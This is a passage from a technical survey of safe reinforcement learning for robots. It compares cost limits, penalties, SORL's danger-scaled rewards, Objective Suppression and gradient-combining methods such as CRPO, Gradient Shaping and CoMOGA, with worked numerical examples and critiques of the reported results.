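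Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties and multi-objective methods describe the problem better than limits do when a quantity is a soft preference or when nobody can name a meaningful threshold. To choose between the two approaches, the designer can ask whether they would accept a worse value of the quantity in exchange for enough performance, as someone might accept a colder room for a lower energy bill.

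One reply to the case for limits is that they need tuning too. Because results vary between seeds, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need, and this margin is another number to choose. The multiplier also needs a step size or gains. Ramirez and colleagues answer that a poor weight changes the problem being solved, while a poor step size only leads to a worse solution of the right problem. In their classification task, a wide range of step sizes worked but only a narrow range of weights did. The PID result on PointGoal1 makes the distinction less clear. With a limit of 10, the agent ended close to the policy that a fixed weight had produced for a limit of 25, so for someone who asked for 10, the poor gains had much the same effect as a wrong weight.

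Limits are also often arbitrary. Ray and colleagues used 25 for all 18 Safety Gym tasks, whether the robot was a simple point or a four-legged walker. Hazra and colleagues also used 25 for their speed-limit and navigation tests, and Yang and colleagues used half of what an unconstrained agent incurred. None of these numbers comes from a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, yet they strongly affect the results. On PointGoal1, raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased the gradient update's return from 6.6 to 22.8. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it applies less to limits in practice, which a regulator or a manufacturer's specification may set.

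A designer can use a front to see how much return a limit would sacrifice before committing to it. On PointCircle1, the front shows that tightening the limit from 150 to 20 would lose little return, while going much below 20 would lose a lot. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods at several limits on each task, chosen from both the steep and the flat parts of its front. If a single Lagrangian run converges, its multiplier gives the front's slope at the limit, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as a learned price, but it does not show how the slope changes further along a curved front.

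Tracing the whole Pareto front takes many training runs, including some with low weights on safety that produce dangerous policies, so designers can usually do it only in simulation. A designer with a good simulator can use the front to choose a limit and then train the real robot to meet it. Without one, the designer has to set the limit from what is known about the harm, and will find out only during training how much the limit reduces performance.

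## Scaling the task reward by predicted danger: Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning

Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning (SORL), which Honari and colleagues use to argue against restricting the policy search, changes only the reward for each action. It lowers the reward for steps that a safety critic predicts to be dangerous and applies a fixed penalty for a violation.

### A penalty that outweighs any reward

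SORL takes its fixed penalty from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022). The penalty must be large enough to outweigh any reward the agent collects before an accident.

A robot can be certain to have an accident well before it happens, like a car that is too close to a cliff to stop. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it ends in a violation, and they assume that the violation comes within $H^*$ steps. After the violation, the robot stays in the unsafe state and pays $C$ at every step forever. An action that leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state can therefore earn at most

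$$\frac{r_{\max}\,(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\,\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. A safe action leaves the robot able to avoid violations forever. Even if it then receives the smallest reward, $r_{\min}$, at every step, its return is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is always the better one if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

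With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and $H^* = 10$, $C$ must exceed 1.21. At that value, the best path to an accident earns 9.6 over ten steps and loses 109.6 afterwards, for a total of −100, the same return as the worst safe path.

The bound rises steeply as accidents take longer to unfold relative to how far ahead the robot looks. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 4.7 if accidents unfold within ten steps and 387 if they unfold within fifty.

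In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study a single penalty applied at the moment of failure. They prove that in a deterministic system where failure follows within a bounded time, some finite penalty is always enough. Any larger penalty also works, and the resulting policy collects as much reward as any policy that never fails. For the values above, their formula gives a penalty of about 124. This is about a hundred times larger than 1.21 because the robot receives it only once, whereas a penalty of 1.21 at every step forever adds up to about 121 after discounting.

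Larger penalties, however, slow learning. Thomas and colleagues apply their penalty in SMBPO, an algorithm that trains partly on short trajectories it simulates with a learned model. When they fixed $C$ at higher values, the robot had fewer violations but learned the task more slowly. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, found a similar trade-off on a grid with lava, where small penalties led to more failures and large ones lengthened training.

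Nangue Tasse and colleagues also derive a penalty for undiscounted tasks that end at either a goal or an unsafe state. The penalty is usually $(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,D/K$, where $D$ is the longest average time to finish among policies that eventually finish, and $K$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. If $D$ is 50 steps and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the penalty is 100 when $K = 1$ and 200 when $K = 0.5$. Since $D$ and $K$ are hard to measure, their algorithm instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest values the learner has estimated so far.

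SORL's bound assumes a deterministic environment. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments, in which an action counts as irrecoverable if even the best later behaviour fails with probability at least $p$. They assume that such an action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their formula gives a usable penalty only if $q\gamma^H$ exceeds $p$, but they also state that $q$ cannot exceed $p$. These conditions contradict each other, so the extension as written does not provide a penalty for a noisy robot.

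### How SORL changes the reward

A penalty at the moment of the accident gives little guidance about the steps before it. Honari and colleagues therefore also scale the reward at every step according to the safety critic's estimate of danger, $Q_{\text{safe}}$. The reward becomes

$$\hat r_t = \begin{cases} (1 - \lambda Q_{\text{safe}})\,r_t & \text{if } r_t \ge 0, \\ \lambda Q_{\text{safe}}\,r_t & \text{if } r_t < 0, \\ -C & \text{if the step causes a violation.} \end{cases}$$

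In SORL, $\lambda$ is a safety weight, and no cost limit drives it up or down as with a Lagrange multiplier. With $\lambda = 1$, the rule has these effects:

| Predicted danger | A reward of +1 becomes | A reward of −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Negative rewards need their own rule because multiplying them by $1 - \lambda Q_{\text{safe}}$ would make a bad step less costly as it became more dangerous. SORL's rule makes danger reduce the reward in both cases. In Honari (2024), *Meta-Optimization in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis that extends the method, both cases fit in one expression:

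$$\max(r_t, 0) - \lambda\, Q_{\text{safe}}\,|r_t|.$$

In this form, SORL closely resembles a weighted sum, because it subtracts predicted danger from the reward with a weight proportional to the size of the reward at that step.

SORL runs on top of soft actor-critic. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws an action from the policy and carries it out without any filter.
2. It takes the higher of two safety critics' estimates as the danger of that action.
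3. It updates its record of the smallest and largest rewards seen so far, and from them computes $C$ and $\lambda$.
4. It changes the reward by the rule above and stores the step in memory, with an extra copy in a separate memory if it caused a violation.
5. It trains the policy on the changed rewards, and the safety critics on both memories.

The separate memory lets the safety critics see violations often, even when they are rare.

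An unrestricted search has an advantage when the safety critic overestimates the danger of an action. Unlike a filter, SORL lets the robot try the action, and a harmless outcome then corrects the critic. The advantage shrinks as the policy learns to avoid the action.

Because $C$ is computed from past rewards, the first violations can enter the memory with weak penalties. If the robot has received only rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, the bound is 0.12, a tenth of what it would be for rewards between −1 and 1.

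### How the new reward changes the task

Negative rewards disappear wherever the predicted danger is zero, so SORL can change which safe policy is best. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 for each metre it moves towards its goal and loses 1 for each metre it moves away. Moving one metre forward and one metre back normally earns almost nothing. On an empty stretch of floor under SORL, the forward metre still earns 1 but the backward metre earns 0. With a discount of 0.99, rocking back and forth forever is worth about 50, whereas driving straight to a goal ten metres away is worth 9.6. Rocking is therefore a better policy than delivering the parcel unless the bonus for arriving is more than about 45.

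A plain penalty for failure does not have this problem. Massiani and colleagues show that once the penalty is large enough, it lowers the value only of states from which failure is certain. All other states have the same values as in the original task with failures forbidden. SORL's scaling also changes rewards in safe states, so it loses this property. Its effect is probably small in tasks where the robot has to run as fast as possible, because running steadily forwards earns more than rocking.

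The scaling also has no effect on a step whose reward is zero, however dangerous the step is. If the warehouse robot earned a reward only on delivery, the safety critic would not change any reward before then, and the robot would learn about danger only from the final penalty.

Honari and colleagues sought a reward under which a policy with a higher score is always at least as good on both return and cost. No single score can guarantee this in general. Neither Sprint nor Wait dominates the other, but any score must rank one above the other or tie them. SORL therefore trades off return and safety, as a weighted sum does, and $\lambda$ and $C$ determine the trade-off.

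The new reward also depends on the policy, because the safety critic predicts danger under the policy's future behaviour. The same step gets a smaller reward under a reckless policy than under a careful one. *Safety Modulation* (2025), which also scales rewards with a safety critic, points out that this dependence makes the policy gradient fundamentally different from the ordinary one, and includes it in the gradient. SORL instead treats the estimated danger as a fixed number and stores the scaled reward, so its memory contains rewards based on how earlier policies behaved.

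### What the safety theorem guarantees

Honari and colleagues prove that, under a condition on $\lambda$, every safe action has a higher optimal value than every unsafe one. They assume that:

- a violation follows within $H^*$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state;
- rewards are bounded, with some negative and some positive;
- each state is either definitely unsafe or definitely not.

The proof compares the worst safe path with the best unsafe one. On a safe path, the predicted danger is at most $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$, the safety critic's discount, so the worst return is $\lambda\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. On an unsafe path, the predicted danger at step $t$ is at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^{H^*-t}$, because the violation is at most $H^*-t$ steps away. If the path lasts $x$ steps, its return is at most

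$$R(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{x-1} \gamma^t\big(1 - \lambda\gamma_{\text{safe}}^{H^*-t}\big)\,r_{\max} \;-\; \frac{C\,\gamma^x}{1-\gamma}.$$

The margin between the two is

$$\Delta = \frac{\lambda\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} - \max_{1 \le x \le H^*} R(x),$$

and the guarantee requires $\Delta > 0$. Honari and colleagues call $\Delta$ the degree of aggressiveness. The designer chooses its value, and SORL looks for a $\lambda$ that produces it. They describe values close to zero as aggressive because, in their account, these favour performance over avoiding failures.

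The table gives the margin for rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, $H^* = 10$, $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.8$ and $C$ at its bound of 1.21.

| Safety weight $\lambda$ | Worst safe return | Best unsafe return | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | −40 | −101.7 | 61.7 |
| 1 | −80 | −103.4 | 23.4 |
| 1.3 | −104 | −104.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | −120 | −105.0 | −15.0 |

Over this range, $\Delta \approx 100 - 76.6\lambda$. A larger safety weight narrows the margin, and the guarantee fails above about 1.3, because the proof allows for a safe path on which the critic predicts a danger of 0.8 at every step. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the reward on that path much more than on the unsafe path, where the predicted danger may be low until just before the accident.

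The margin is largest at $\lambda = 0$, where the safety critic has no effect. The guarantee therefore comes from $C$ and from the removal of negative rewards. Without $C$, the margin would be at most $-9.6 - 76.6\lambda$, which is negative for every weight. At $\lambda = 1$, raising $C$ by 0.1 adds about 9 to the margin.

Given these figures, the word "aggressive" also seems questionable. A $\Delta$ near zero corresponds to a weight of 1.3, which cuts rewards heavily near danger, while a $\Delta$ of 100 corresponds to no cut. However, if the best reward is more than about 24 times the size of the worst, raising $\lambda$ widens the margin instead, at least for moderate weights. The same target can therefore make SORL more sensitive to predicted danger in one task and less sensitive in another.

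### One penalty or an endless series

The proof applies a penalty of $C$ at every step after a violation, forever, but SORL's pseudocode stores a single reward of $-C$ and the episode ends. Thomas and colleagues account for the endless penalties by assigning every unsafe state a value of $-C/(1-\gamma)$, or −121 in the example. The SORL pseudocode has no such step. If the learner treats the violation as an ordinary end of the episode, the penalty is about a hundred times smaller than in the proof.

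This difference can change which path is better. With $\lambda = 1$, the best unsafe path in the example earns 6.2 from scaled rewards over ten steps. A single penalty at the end reduces that to 5.1, whereas the endless penalty reduces it to −103.4. Under the single penalty, a robot whose only safe option is to stand still and earn nothing would do better by crashing. Staying safe would be better if it could safely earn more than about 0.05 per step, so the single penalty may do no harm in tasks where safe policies earn steady rewards.

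Randomness is also a problem, because the third assumption requires each state to be clearly safe or unsafe but does not require the robot's movements to be predictable. If a gust of wind can push a drone out of its permitted area from any position, no action guarantees a future without violations, and the proof's lower bound for safe actions fails.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would cover only the policy that training eventually reaches, with an exact safety critic. It does not limit how many accidents the robot has before then.

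### Results on seven simulated robots

Honari and colleagues tested SORL on seven tasks. Four simulated robots had to run fast without falling or exceeding a speed limit. An ant-like robot and a drone had to move in a circle while staying inside an area narrower than the circle. A robot hand had to turn an egg without applying more than 20 newtons of force to it.

The experiments compared SORL with six methods. Three were Lagrangian methods: standard Lagrangian relaxation, reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO) and risk-sensitive policy optimization (RSPO). Two, SQRL and Recovery RL, use a safety critic to intervene when the policy proposes a dangerous action. The sixth, SAC+C, was soft actor-critic with the penalty $C$ but no reward scaling.

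The researchers trained every method without pretraining and ended each episode at the first violation. They also removed the "alive bonus", a reward that such tasks often give for each step the robot stays upright, so that the task reward would not already encourage safety. They measured the return and the share of training episodes that ended in failure.

| Task | SORL compared with the other methods |
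|---|---|
| Cheetah (running) | Better on both return and failures |
| Hopper (running) | Better on both return and failures |
| Walker2D (running) | Higher return, close to the best on failures |
| Drone (circling) | Higher return, close to the best on failures |
| Ant (running) | Fewer failures, comparable return |
| Ant (circling) | Fewer failures, comparable return |
| Hand turning an egg | Fewer failures, comparable return |

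SORL thus won clearly on both measures in two of the seven tasks. In the other five, it won clearly on one measure and was not far behind on the other. This is a good record across quite different robots. Honari and colleagues report learning curves averaged over random seeds but do not state how many seeds they used, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are.

The lack of pretraining matters most for SQRL and Recovery RL, which are meant to learn about danger before the task begins. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports the effect of pretraining on another method that blocks unsafe manoeuvres. On a large driving map, the method had almost no violations with a pretrained critic. When it learned the critic during the task, its violations were no longer close to zero, though it still had 83% to 87% fewer than the two baselines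 that consistently solved the task. The SORL experiments are therefore a fair test when no earlier data is available, but they do not show that SORL would beat SQRL or Recovery RL if those methods were pretrained.

The results are also weaker evidence about restrictions than Honari and colleagues suggest. Only SQRL and Recovery RL stop the robot from carrying out actions that its policy proposes. The three Lagrangian methods and SAC+C let it try any action, as SORL does, so outperforming them supports SORL's way of changing the reward but not its unrestricted exploration.

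SAC+C is the most informative baseline because it differs from SORL mainly in the scaling. In theory, a large enough penalty makes the final policy safe without scaling, so any benefit of the scaling should appear as faster learning or fewer accidents during training. Honari and colleagues include SAC+C to isolate this effect, but they don't discuss its results separately. The comparison covers only model-free methods, so it leaves out SMBPO, the method that the penalty comes from. In Thomas and colleagues' own tests on four simulated robots, SMBPO had far fewer violations than SQRL, Recovery RL and two Lagrangian methods, with similar or better returns.

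### Whether SORL removes a tuned threshold

Honari and colleagues present the absence of a danger threshold as SORL's main practical advantage. But SORL still needs a value of $\Delta$, which they tuned separately for each task. The chosen values ranged from about 0 to about 500, and a change of around 50 was enough to alter performance significantly.

In tests of several $\Delta$ values on two robots, Walker2D earned higher returns with fewer violations when $\Delta$ was low, while the running ant did better when it was high. On Walker2D, even a negative $\Delta$, for which the theorem gives no guarantee, led to fewer violations than a value in the hundreds. Meeting the theorem's condition therefore did not reliably predict safety during training.

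Honari and colleagues attribute the difference between the robots to their dynamics, but the reward ranges could also explain it. Lowering $\Delta$ strengthens the effect of predicted danger when a task's worst rewards are fairly large compared with its best, and weakens it when they are tiny. If the two robots differed in this respect, the same change in $\Delta$ would have had opposite effects on them.

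In his thesis, Honari argues that $\Delta$ differs in kind from a cost limit. A limit determines how tightly the method restricts the policy, and the trade-off between reward and safety follows from the optimisation, whereas $\Delta$ specifies the trade-off directly. This reasonably describes how a designer would use $\Delta$, but $\Delta$ is harder to interpret than a limit. It is a difference between two worst-case returns, so multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies it by 10. With rewards between −1 and 1 and the settings used above, it cannot exceed 100. A designer who will accept one collision in a thousand trips can enter that rate as a limit on the probability of failure, but cannot convert it into a value of $\Delta$.

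Honari also used $H^* = 10$ for every task and a safety discount of 0.5 for the cheetah and 0.6 for the others. Thomas and colleagues had found these discounts by tuning Recovery RL on the cheetah, hopper and ant, so SORL benefited from tuning done for a method with a threshold. With a discount of 0.6 and $\lambda = 1$, a positive reward falls noticeably only shortly before an accident. An accident certain to happen in three steps reduces the reward by 22%, and one ten steps away reduces it by less than 1%.

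SORL therefore replaces one tuned number with another. This may still be an improvement, because a poor $\Delta$ discourages useful actions without forbidding them. Honari and colleagues varied only $\Delta$. Showing an improvement would also require varying the other methods' thresholds over comparable ranges and measuring how much each method's performance dropped.

### Adjusting the safety weight automatically

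Honari also developed an adaptive version, ASORL, which adjusts $\lambda$ during training. It computes how a small change in $\lambda$ would alter the next policy update, and how that update would alter the expected return on the original task. It then moves $\lambda$ in the direction that raises this return. ASORL accepts the new $\lambda$ only if $\Delta$ stays above zero.

This condition adds a constraint to a method designed to avoid one, but it restricts only a single number in the reward and leaves the policy free. Honari first tried to enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier, but the results depended heavily on the multiplier's value. Rejecting any change that breaks the condition avoids the need to choose that value.

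With rewards between −1 and 1 and a safety discount of 0.6, the constraint offers limited protection because $\Delta$ stays positive for every $\lambda$ below about 1.7, including zero. ASORL adjusts $\lambda$ only to increase the task return, so if ignoring predicted danger raised the return, $\lambda$ could fall until the safety critic had almost no influence, leaving the penalty $C$ as the only protection.

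ASORL improves on SORL's reward storage by keeping the original reward in memory and scaling it at training time with the current safety critic, so old estimates of danger do not persist. It also gives the value network a representation of $\lambda$ as an additional input, which makes the effect of $\lambda$ computable.

ASORL was among the best methods in the four running tasks, but other methods dominated it in the two circling tasks and the egg task. Honari suggests that optimising $\lambda$ needs too many samples in those three tasks, and that errors in the neural networks that estimate the effect of $\lambda$ may also contribute. On the circling ant, $\Delta$ ended up close to the value he had chosen by hand for SORL, yet ASORL still did worse, possibly because $\lambda$ fluctuated a lot during training and the reward changed with it.

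### Objective Suppression

A constrained problem can also lead to a similar way of reducing reward near danger. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) object that a limit on average cost permits dangerous behaviour in rare situations, so they require the predicted danger to stay below a limit $\epsilon$ for every state and action that the policy can reach.

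The Lagrangian form of this problem needs a separate multiplier for every state and action. To avoid learning them all, Zhou and colleagues begin with a simple rule applied after each trip. If no violation followed a step, the policy learns from the task reward at that step. If one did, the policy learns only to reduce danger. Since switching between the two goals makes training noisy, they replace the rule with its average over many trips, which weights each goal by the probability that it would apply. Their method, Objective Suppression, approximates these probabilities and gives each action the score

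$$e^{-\kappa \sum_i Q_i}\; Q_r \;-\; \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^2.$$

Here $Q_r$ is the expected future task reward and $Q_i$ is the predicted danger of type $i$, such as a collision or a fall. The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly danger reduces the reward, and $w_i$ is the weight on danger $i$. With one danger and $\kappa = 3$, a predicted danger of 0.1 reduces the expected future reward to 74% of its original value, and a predicted danger of 0.5 reduces it to 22%.

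Where the predicted danger is zero, the score equals the ordinary future reward, including any negative part. Objective Suppression therefore avoids SORL's problem with the robot that rocks back and forth. But it can favor dangerous actions when rewards are negative, which SORL prevents with a separate rule for negative rewards. An action with a future reward of −10 and a danger of 0.5 has a suppressed reward of −2.2, which is higher than a safe action's reward of −5. The robot would choose the dangerous action unless $w$ were above about 11.

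Zhou and colleagues show that, apart from an overall factor that gives dangerous actions less influence, the score matches the Lagrangian form if the multiplier for danger $i$ is $w_i Q_i e^{\kappa \sum_j Q_j}$, where the sum runs over all the dangers. For a single danger with $w = 1$ and $\kappa = 3$, this multiplier rises from 0.13 at a danger of 0.1 to 2.2 at a danger of 0.5. A true Lagrange multiplier would keep growing while the danger exceeded the limit, but this one depends only on the current predictions of danger. The limit $\epsilon$ does not appear in the final score, so although the method is derived from a constrained problem, it trains on a joint objective.

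In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues combined this score with Recovery RL, so a recovery policy still took over when the predicted danger was too high. They applied the suppression to both the task policy and the recovery policy, and trained the safety critic during the task without pretraining. In the first test, an ant-like robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing, and they ran each method with five seeds.

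| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned fixed penalty | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 |
| With suppression, $\kappa = 3$ | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| With suppression, $\kappa = 1$ | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 |

With $\kappa = 3$, suppression reduced collisions by a third and reward by 5%. Zhou and colleagues believe suppression helped the recovery policy balance its two goals. Without it, the robot ignored obstacles when the weight on staying upright was high and collapsed in front of them when the weight was low.

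The second test was a driving simulator, with three seeds per method.

| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Departures from the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned fixed penalty | 159 | 0.55 | 63 |
| Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33 |
| With suppression | 83 | 0.08 | 13 |

Compared with Recovery RL, suppression cut collisions by two thirds but also reduced the reward by a third, which Zhou and colleagues call a small decrease. The loss is hard to measure precisely because Recovery RL's reward varied greatly between seeds, but the averages do not support their claim that the method can match the baselines' reward.

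They also tested a variant on driving data from thousands of real miles. Compared with Recovery RL alone, the cars travelled further, their collision rate improved by 2%, and harsh braking improved by 38%. A real fleet performed much as the cars had in simulation. The method still needs tuning, because $\kappa$ strongly affects the results and the direction of its effect is hard to predict. In the ant test, lowering $\kappa$ from 3 to 1 should have shifted weight towards the task, but the robot had fewer collisions, more collapses and a lower reward.

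## Combining the reward and safety gradients at each update

SORL and Objective Suppression merge reward and danger into one score before the learner computes a gradient. Other methods compute separate gradients for return and cost, then set how to combine them at every update. The angle between the gradients shows how strongly the goals conflict for the current policy, and a method can adjust its step accordingly.

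### Conflict and projection

These methods use a reward gradient $g$ and a safety gradient $s$, which points opposite to the cost gradient. The gradients $g$ and $s$ conflict when the angle between them is above 90 degrees, because a small step along either one then worsens the other objective.

In the earlier CPO example, the reward gradient was $(1, 0)$ and the cost gradient was $(0.8, 0.6)$. The safety gradient is the negative of the cost gradient, $(-0.8, -0.6)$, and makes a 143-degree angle with the reward gradient.

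Simply averaging the two gradients lets the longer one dominate. If every reward were ten times as large, the reward gradient would be $(10, 0)$ and the average would be $(4.6, -0.3)$, which raises cost by 3.5. Yu and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy for networks that learn several tasks at once. It removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g' = g - \frac{g^\top s}{s^\top s}\,s, \qquad s' = s - \frac{s^\top g}{g^\top g}\,g.$$

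With the original rewards, this gives $g' = (0.36, -0.48)$ and $s' = (0, -0.6)$. Their average, $(0.18, -0.54)$, raises return by 0.18 and lowers cost by 0.18. With rewards ten times as large, the average becomes $(1.8, -2.7)$, and cost still falls by 0.18.

Projection matters less when the gradients have the same length. In the original example, the plain average is $(0.1, -0.3)$, which has the same direction as the projected average but is shorter.

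A small enough projected step improves both goals unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. But the closer they are to opposite, the less of each gradient remains after projection. Projection alone therefore helps little where CPO gets stuck, because progress and risk rise together there.

### Switching between reward and cost steps

CRPO, an algorithm by Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), uses only one of the two gradients at each update. It takes a step to increase reward if the estimated cost is within the limit, and a step to reduce cost otherwise.

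The robot from the earlier example mixes policies A and B with a cost limit of 2. If each step changes its expected cost by 1, CRPO starting from a cost of 1 produces costs of 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on. CRPO has no multiplier that can lag behind the cost, so with exact estimates it never exceeds the limit by more than one step. Smaller steps would reduce the excess. But each step optimizes only reward or only safety, and the policy keeps swinging between the two.

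*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces PCRPO, which switches between the reward and safety gradients more gradually. It follows the reward gradient when the policy is well below the safety limit and the safety gradient when the policy is well above it. In a band around the limit, it averages the two gradients. If they conflict, it first removes from each the component that opposes the other.

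Kanwar and colleagues argue that when violations are frequent or hard to eliminate, both algorithms use almost all of their steps to reduce cost. With a limit of zero, for example, CRPO takes a cost step if a batch of trips contains even one contact. They could not test the claim because neither algorithm's code was public.

### Several constraints at once

A self-driving car may have to avoid collisions, stay in its lane and keep above a minimum speed. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024) study conflicts between such constraints rather than between reward and safety. They call two constraints conflicting if their gradients point in nearly opposite directions and redundant if the gradients point in nearly the same direction. In their driving example, lane keeping is redundant with collision avoidance but conflicts with the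 minimum speed. These labels apply only to the current policy and can change during training.

Yao and colleagues accept that averaging all the constraint gradients should in principle lead to the best policy, but they are concerned about problems while the agent learns. Redundant constraints make the agent too cautious because the same danger is counted twice, and conflicting constraints can trap it near its starting point.

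Their method, Gradient Shaping, works on top of a Lagrangian learner. At each update it:

1. puts the constraints in random order and keeps the first;
2. goes through the rest, keeping each one only if it is neither redundant nor in conflict with those already kept;
3. picks one of the kept constraints at random;
4. multiplies that constraint's gradient by the share of constraints kept, and uses it as the whole safety part of the update.

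Suppose two of three constraints are redundant and the third conflicts with both. The method then always keeps only one and scales its gradient by a third. Each constraint is kept a third of the time, so on average it has a ninth of its usual weight. The multipliers can rise to compensate, but until they do, the constraints have much less influence on the policy.

The convergence theorem is weak. It bounds the average squared length of the shaped safety gradient by three terms, one of which is $G^2$ times the average number of constraints removed, where $G$ is the largest possible length of a constraint gradient. This term does not shrink with more training. Ignoring the multipliers, the squared length cannot exceed $G^2$, so the theorem adds nothing when the method removes an average of one or more constraints per update.

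The experiments are more persuasive. Yao and colleagues added speed constraints to tasks that had only a boundary or collision cost, and trained four Lagrangian learners with five seeds each. They compared Gradient Shaping with penalising all constraints equally, penalising one at random, and penalising only the one furthest over its limit. The table gives the average reward, then the worst cost as a multiple of its limit.

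| Task | Gradient Shaping | All constraints | One at random | Worst constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling drone, two constraints | 367, 0.92 | 230, 0.84 | 425, 2.21 | 242, 0.84 |
| Circling drone, three constraints | 551, 1.01 | 312, 1.75 | 633, 3.06 | 314, 1.70 |
| Circling car, three constraints | 197, 0.72 | 22, 2.94 | 213, 1.44 | 5, 2.73 |

The third constraint was a minimum speed, which tends to conflict with the maximum speed. When it was included, penalising every constraint gave less reward and more violations than Gradient Shaping. Random selection earned the most reward but broke the limits. Yao and colleagues label random selection "CRPO", but they had turned it into a Lagrangian method, so its results do not measure the original algorithm. On a task where a car drives to goals under two constraints, random selection did better than Gradient Shaping, earning 31.4 at 1.03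 times the limit, against 30.6 at 1.11 times.

Another experiment increased the number of constraints on one task. Gradient Shaping performed consistently, while penalising all the constraints or only the worst one did not reliably produce safe policies. Random selection produced a high-reward but unsafe policy. But the extra constraints had thresholds similar to the existing ones, which favours Gradient Shaping because it is designed to discard duplicates.

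### Several task objectives under a safety limit

Task objectives can conflict with each other as well. A walking robot may have to follow speed commands and save energy while keeping its balance. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by turning the objectives into constraints on the update. Their algorithm, CoMOGA, looks for the smallest step $x$ that solves

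$$\min_x \; x^\top H x \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^\top x \ge \omega_i e_i, \qquad b_k^\top x + J_{c_k}(\pi) \le d_k.$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of task objective $i$, $e_i$ is the most this objective could gain in one step, and $\omega_i$ is the user's preference weight for it. The second condition is the linearised cost limit, as in CPO. If the solution is longer than the trust region allows, CoMOGA shortens it.

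Suppose the speed objective has gradient $(1, 0)$, the energy objective has gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and both have a weight of 0.5. A step of length at most 1 can improve each objective by at most 1, so with these weights CoMOGA requires each to gain 0.5. The smallest step that achieves this is $(0.5, 1)$, which CoMOGA shortens to about $(0.45, 0.89)$, so both objectives gain about 0.45. Multiplying the speed reward by 10 also multiplies its required gain by 10, so the step stays the same. With the same scaling, a full-length step along the weighted sum of the gradients would point almost entirely along the speed gradient and reduce the energy objective by 0.53.

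CoMOGA trains a single network that takes the preference weights as an input, so the user can choose a trade-off after training. Kim and colleagues compared it with four other methods on two-legged and four-legged robots, with constraints on balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. CoMOGA met all the constraints, and its policies dominated the largest range of outcomes and left the smallest gaps between trade-offs. The advantage was clearest for the two-legged robot, which falls over easily if one objective outweighs the others. On four Safety Gymnasium tasks, CoMOGA again dominated the largest range and met every limit, while two of the other methods broke a limit on at least one task.

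An ablation on the legged robots tested the two parts of the design separately. When Kim and colleagues replaced the required gains with a weighted sum, the robots still met their limits but covered a smaller range of trade-offs. When they instead replaced the linearised limits with Lagrange multipliers, cost became unstable. Avoiding conflict therefore improved task performance, and handling the limits directly kept the robots safe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding conflict may leave parts of the Pareto front unexplored, because some good trade-offs can be reached only by letting one objective get worse.

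Gu, Sel and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Balanced*, from the group that developed PCRPO, combine CRPO's switching with a similar treatment of the task objectives. When the policy approximately meets every limit, their algorithm, CR-MOPO, chooses the direction $x$ that solves

$$\max_x \min_i \Big\{ \xi_i\, g_i^\top x - \tfrac{\psi_1}{2}\, x^\top F x - \tfrac{\psi_2}{2}\, \lVert x - v_0 \rVert^2 \Big\}.$$

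The first term favours the objective with the smallest gain after each gain is weighted by its preference $\xi_i$. The second limits the change in behaviour, measured with the matrix $F$, and the third keeps the step near $v_0$, the weighted average of the gradients. Counterintuitively, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first term is balanced when the less important objective gains four times as much as the other, so the user's priorities are reflected mainly in $v_0$.

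When the policy breaks one or more limits, CR-MOPO picks one of them and updates the policy to reduce only the corresponding cost. At the end of training, it returns a policy drawn at random from those that passed the check, because the convergence proof applies to their average. Gu and colleagues report that, on simulated robot tasks they designed, CR-MOPO balances reward and violations better than CRPO and LP3, an earlier constrained multi-objective method.

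CoMOGA and CR-MOPO avoid conflict only among task objectives. Once the policy breaks a safety limit, both stop optimizing those objectives until it is safe again, much as CPO does in its recovery steps.

### Requiring part of the best available cost reduction

Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), the algorithm of Kanwar and colleagues, has no such recovery phase. It is for tasks where any violation is unacceptable, so its cost limit is zero. At each update, it works out how far the cost could fall within the trust region and requires only a fraction $\beta$ of that fall. It then chooses the policy with the highest return among those that achieve it:

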